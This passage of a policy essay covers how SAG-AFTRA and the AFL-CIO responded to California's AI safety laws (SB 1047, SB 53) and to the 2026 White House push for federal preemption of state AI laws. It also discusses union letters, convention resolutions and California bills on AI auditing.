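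Astin had campaigned for SB 1047 in 2024, but as president he went to Washington for other causes. SAG-AFTRA's *Spring 2026* (2026), an issue of the union's magazine, reports that he spoke there in support of the NO FAKES Act, federal incentives for film production, and a tax change for performers.

SAG-AFTRA did much of its AI work outside legislatures. In March 2026, during negotiations with the studios over a new contract, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland said at an AFL-CIO summit in Washington that collective bargaining was the "fastest and most effective way" to regulate AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Actors Union Pushes for Tax On AI Film Characters to Curb Use* (2026). He was right about digital replicas, since the 2023 contract came almost a year before California's replica laws. But bargaining could not address the dangers SB 1047 targeted, because the union has no contract that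 could stop an AI company from releasing an unsafe model.

### Why preemption matters to SB 53

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject entirely. Many technology companies wanted Congress to do this for AI, complaining that they would otherwise have to follow 50 sets of rules. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a large budget bill, and supporters then tried to attach one to the annual defense bill. After that also failed, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but this one called for proposals to Congress, as CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* notes.

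The proposals came on March 20, 2026, in The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The administration asked Congress to override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" and listed three things that states should not do:

- regulate AI development, which the administration considered an interstate matter with implications for foreign policy and national security;
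- unduly burden the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it;
- penalize developers when someone else uses their models unlawfully.

The first item describes SB 53 almost exactly. The law applies only to AI developers, so California would struggle to defend it under the framework's exception for "laws of general applicability". If Newsom had signed SB 1047, the third item would have threatened much of that law too, because the clearest case it covered was a developer whose model had helped a terrorist.

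Little would have replaced SB 53. The administration wanted national security agencies to have enough technical skill to understand frontier models, and wanted them to consult the developers when planning for any concerns. It did not ask Congress to make companies publish their safety plans or report accidents, and it opposed any new federal rulemaking body for AI. CalCompute would probably have survived because it is a state program that does not regulate anyone.

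The unions' own laws were also at risk, though less clearly. Firing a worker on a manager's bad judgment is generally lawful, so a company could argue that the human review in SB 947 burdens the use of AI for a lawful activity. Advertisers could make the same argument about SB 1050, because companies have used cartoon characters to sell breakfast cereal for decades without a disclosure. California could answer that SB 1050 protects consumers from deception, but the exception for consumer protection covers general laws, and SB 1050 is specifically about AI.

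### SAG-AFTRA's answer and the AFL-CIO's

SAG-AFTRA welcomed the framework six days after the White House published it. The union's statement "strongly" supported the call for a federal law against digital replica abuse, though TheWrap's headline applied the word to the whole policy. The union also agreed that courts should settle disputes over training AI models on copyrighted work, and it appreciated the recognition that workers must share in the benefits of AI.

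This was a generous reading of the framework. The administration had written only that Congress "should consider" a law on digital replicas, with exceptions for parody, news and other protected expression. It said it believed that training AI on copyrighted material was lawful, though it was willing to leave the matter to the courts. For workers, it proposed training programs and studies through "non-regulatory methods".

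The union was sponsoring a state AI bill, SB 1050, at about that time, but it did not mention preemption of state laws in the passages that TheWrap published, which seem to make up nearly all of the statement.

The most likely reason is the NO FAKES Act, which SAG-AFTRA needed a Republican Congress to pass and Trump to sign. Criticizing his framework would not have helped. The act would itself preempt some state law. Its 2025 version would replace many state claims over digital replicas in films and other expressive works with a new federal right, but would spare state replica laws that existed by January 2, 2025, including California's two 2024 laws, which took effect a day earlier. SAG-AFTRA members' work is sold in every state, so a strong national rule suits the union, and it had less reason than most unions to defend state power on principle.

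Other unions objected strongly. In November 2025 Shuler had written to members of the House on behalf of all 64 AFL-CIO unions, including SAG-AFTRA, to oppose adding preemption to the defense bill. She opposed any federal ban or limit on state AI rules, arguing that the federal government was failing to act and that states had to be free to do so (AFL-CIO, 2025). Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails* (2026) reported in April that union leaders repeated the criticism when the White House framework came out. SAG-AFTRA declined to comment for that article, citing a media blackout during its contract talks.

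The Federation's position follows from its strategy of pursuing state laws, since preemption could override the ones it had spent two years on. At the February news conference, Gonzalez spoke of a "golden moment before it's too late to pass AI laws at the state level". She also co-chairs an AFL-CIO task force that helps state federations work on AI.

In the spring of 2026, several unions joined AI safety groups in a letter asking Congress to make any federal AI law "a floor, not a ceiling", so that states could add stricter rules. The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) reproduces the letter. The AFL-CIO, SEIU and UFCW signed, as did Encode, a sponsor of both SB 1047 and SB 53. The Future of Life Institute, which had spoken for SB 1047 at a 2024 hearing, signed after the letter went to Congress. The National Association of Voice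 Actors also signed, as did the Writers Guild of America West, which had stayed out of the SB 1047 debate. SAG-AFTRA is not among the signers.

This is the best evidence that something like the 2024 alliance still existed, though with different members and on different terms. In 2024 unions had signed letters for a bill that safety groups had written, whereas here the safety groups signed a letter by labor and its allies about discrimination, surveillance and lost jobs. The two sides did not have to share a view of catastrophic risk. A federal law that stopped states from regulating AI could override both SB 53 and SB 947, so each side could protect its own law by joining the other in opposing preemption. No union is known to have given SB 53 as a reason for opposing it.

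### Signs of a wider concern

The AFL-CIO came closest to the language of SB 1047 at its convention in Minneapolis on June 7 to 10, 2026. In *Resolution 7* (2026), a long statement on jobs and trade, delegates resolved to stop "Big Tech billionaires" from releasing "untested and potentially dangerous technologies". They also declared that unregulated AI endangered safety, privacy and democracy beyond the workplace. The resolution passed easily, according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026).

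The resolution's language about untested technologies resembles that of the actors' 2024 letter to Newsom, but most of its eight principles are about bargaining, training, copyright and civil rights. The principle closest to SB 53 is a demand for "transparency and accountability in AI applications", whereas SB 53 regulates the models that such applications are built on. The resolution doesn't mention weapons, attacks on infrastructure or frontier models, and the only AI bill it names is NO FAKES.

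SAG-AFTRA's delegates also spoke for a resolution on "global AI standards", according to SAG-AFTRA's *Summer 2026* (2026). The resolution, AFL-CIO's *Resolution 9* (2026), is mainly about trade, migration and foreign policy, but one sentence commits the federation to seek global standards for the use of AI. The standards are tied to the AFL-CIO's existing principles for protecting workers, and their stated purpose is the "continuation of human-centric work". This is more modest than the international agreements on dangerous AI that some safety researchers want. Such standards might limit how call centers in different countries used chatbots, but they would not affect whether a company tested the underlying model for help with biological weapons.

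SAG-AFTRA's own resolution focused on jobs. It called for federal tax incentives for film and television production, and delegates passed it unanimously. Crabtree-Ireland also led a session on AI for delegates from other unions. In *SAG-AFTRA ‘On The Threat Of AI In The Workplace’* (2026), the union's news service summed up the session as a warning about copied voices, harvested data and "systems that may one day replace or undercut you".

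The convention elected Astin, one of the most committed union supporters of SB 1047, a vice president on the AFL-CIO's Executive Council, which had submitted the resolution on global standards. In the parts of his keynote that the magazine reported, he talked about labor's influence and the rights to speak and assemble.

Shuler did comment on AI developers' safety practices on the day Newsom signed the workplace bills. On September 29 the heads of six technology companies had signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls and outside auditors. Shuler contrasted the president's praise for "self-regulation" with the laws Newsom had just signed. She was right that binding laws are different from promises, and Jason George and Encode's founder had made the same argument for SB 1047 two years earlier. But the California bills covered employers' use of software, so they were no substitute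 for an accord that dealt mostly with how AI companies handle their most advanced systems.

Two California measures on AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405, offered unions a more direct way to act on that argument in 2026. McNerney, who carried SB 7 and SB 947 for the Federation, introduced SB 813 in 2025 as a plan for private organizations to certify AI models as safe, with some legal protection for the developers they certified. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state and remain independent of the companies they audit. Neither measure was among the bills named in news reports on the Federation's February package, and no union seems to have campaigned publicly for either.

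The unions' apparent silence on SB 813 proves little, because the bill's legal protection for developers could have put them off. Their apparent silence on AB 1405 is harder to explain. That bill had no such protection, its author had long worked with SAG-AFTRA on performers' bills, and it would have helped make outside audits trustworthy, a year after Wiener had dropped audits from SB 53.
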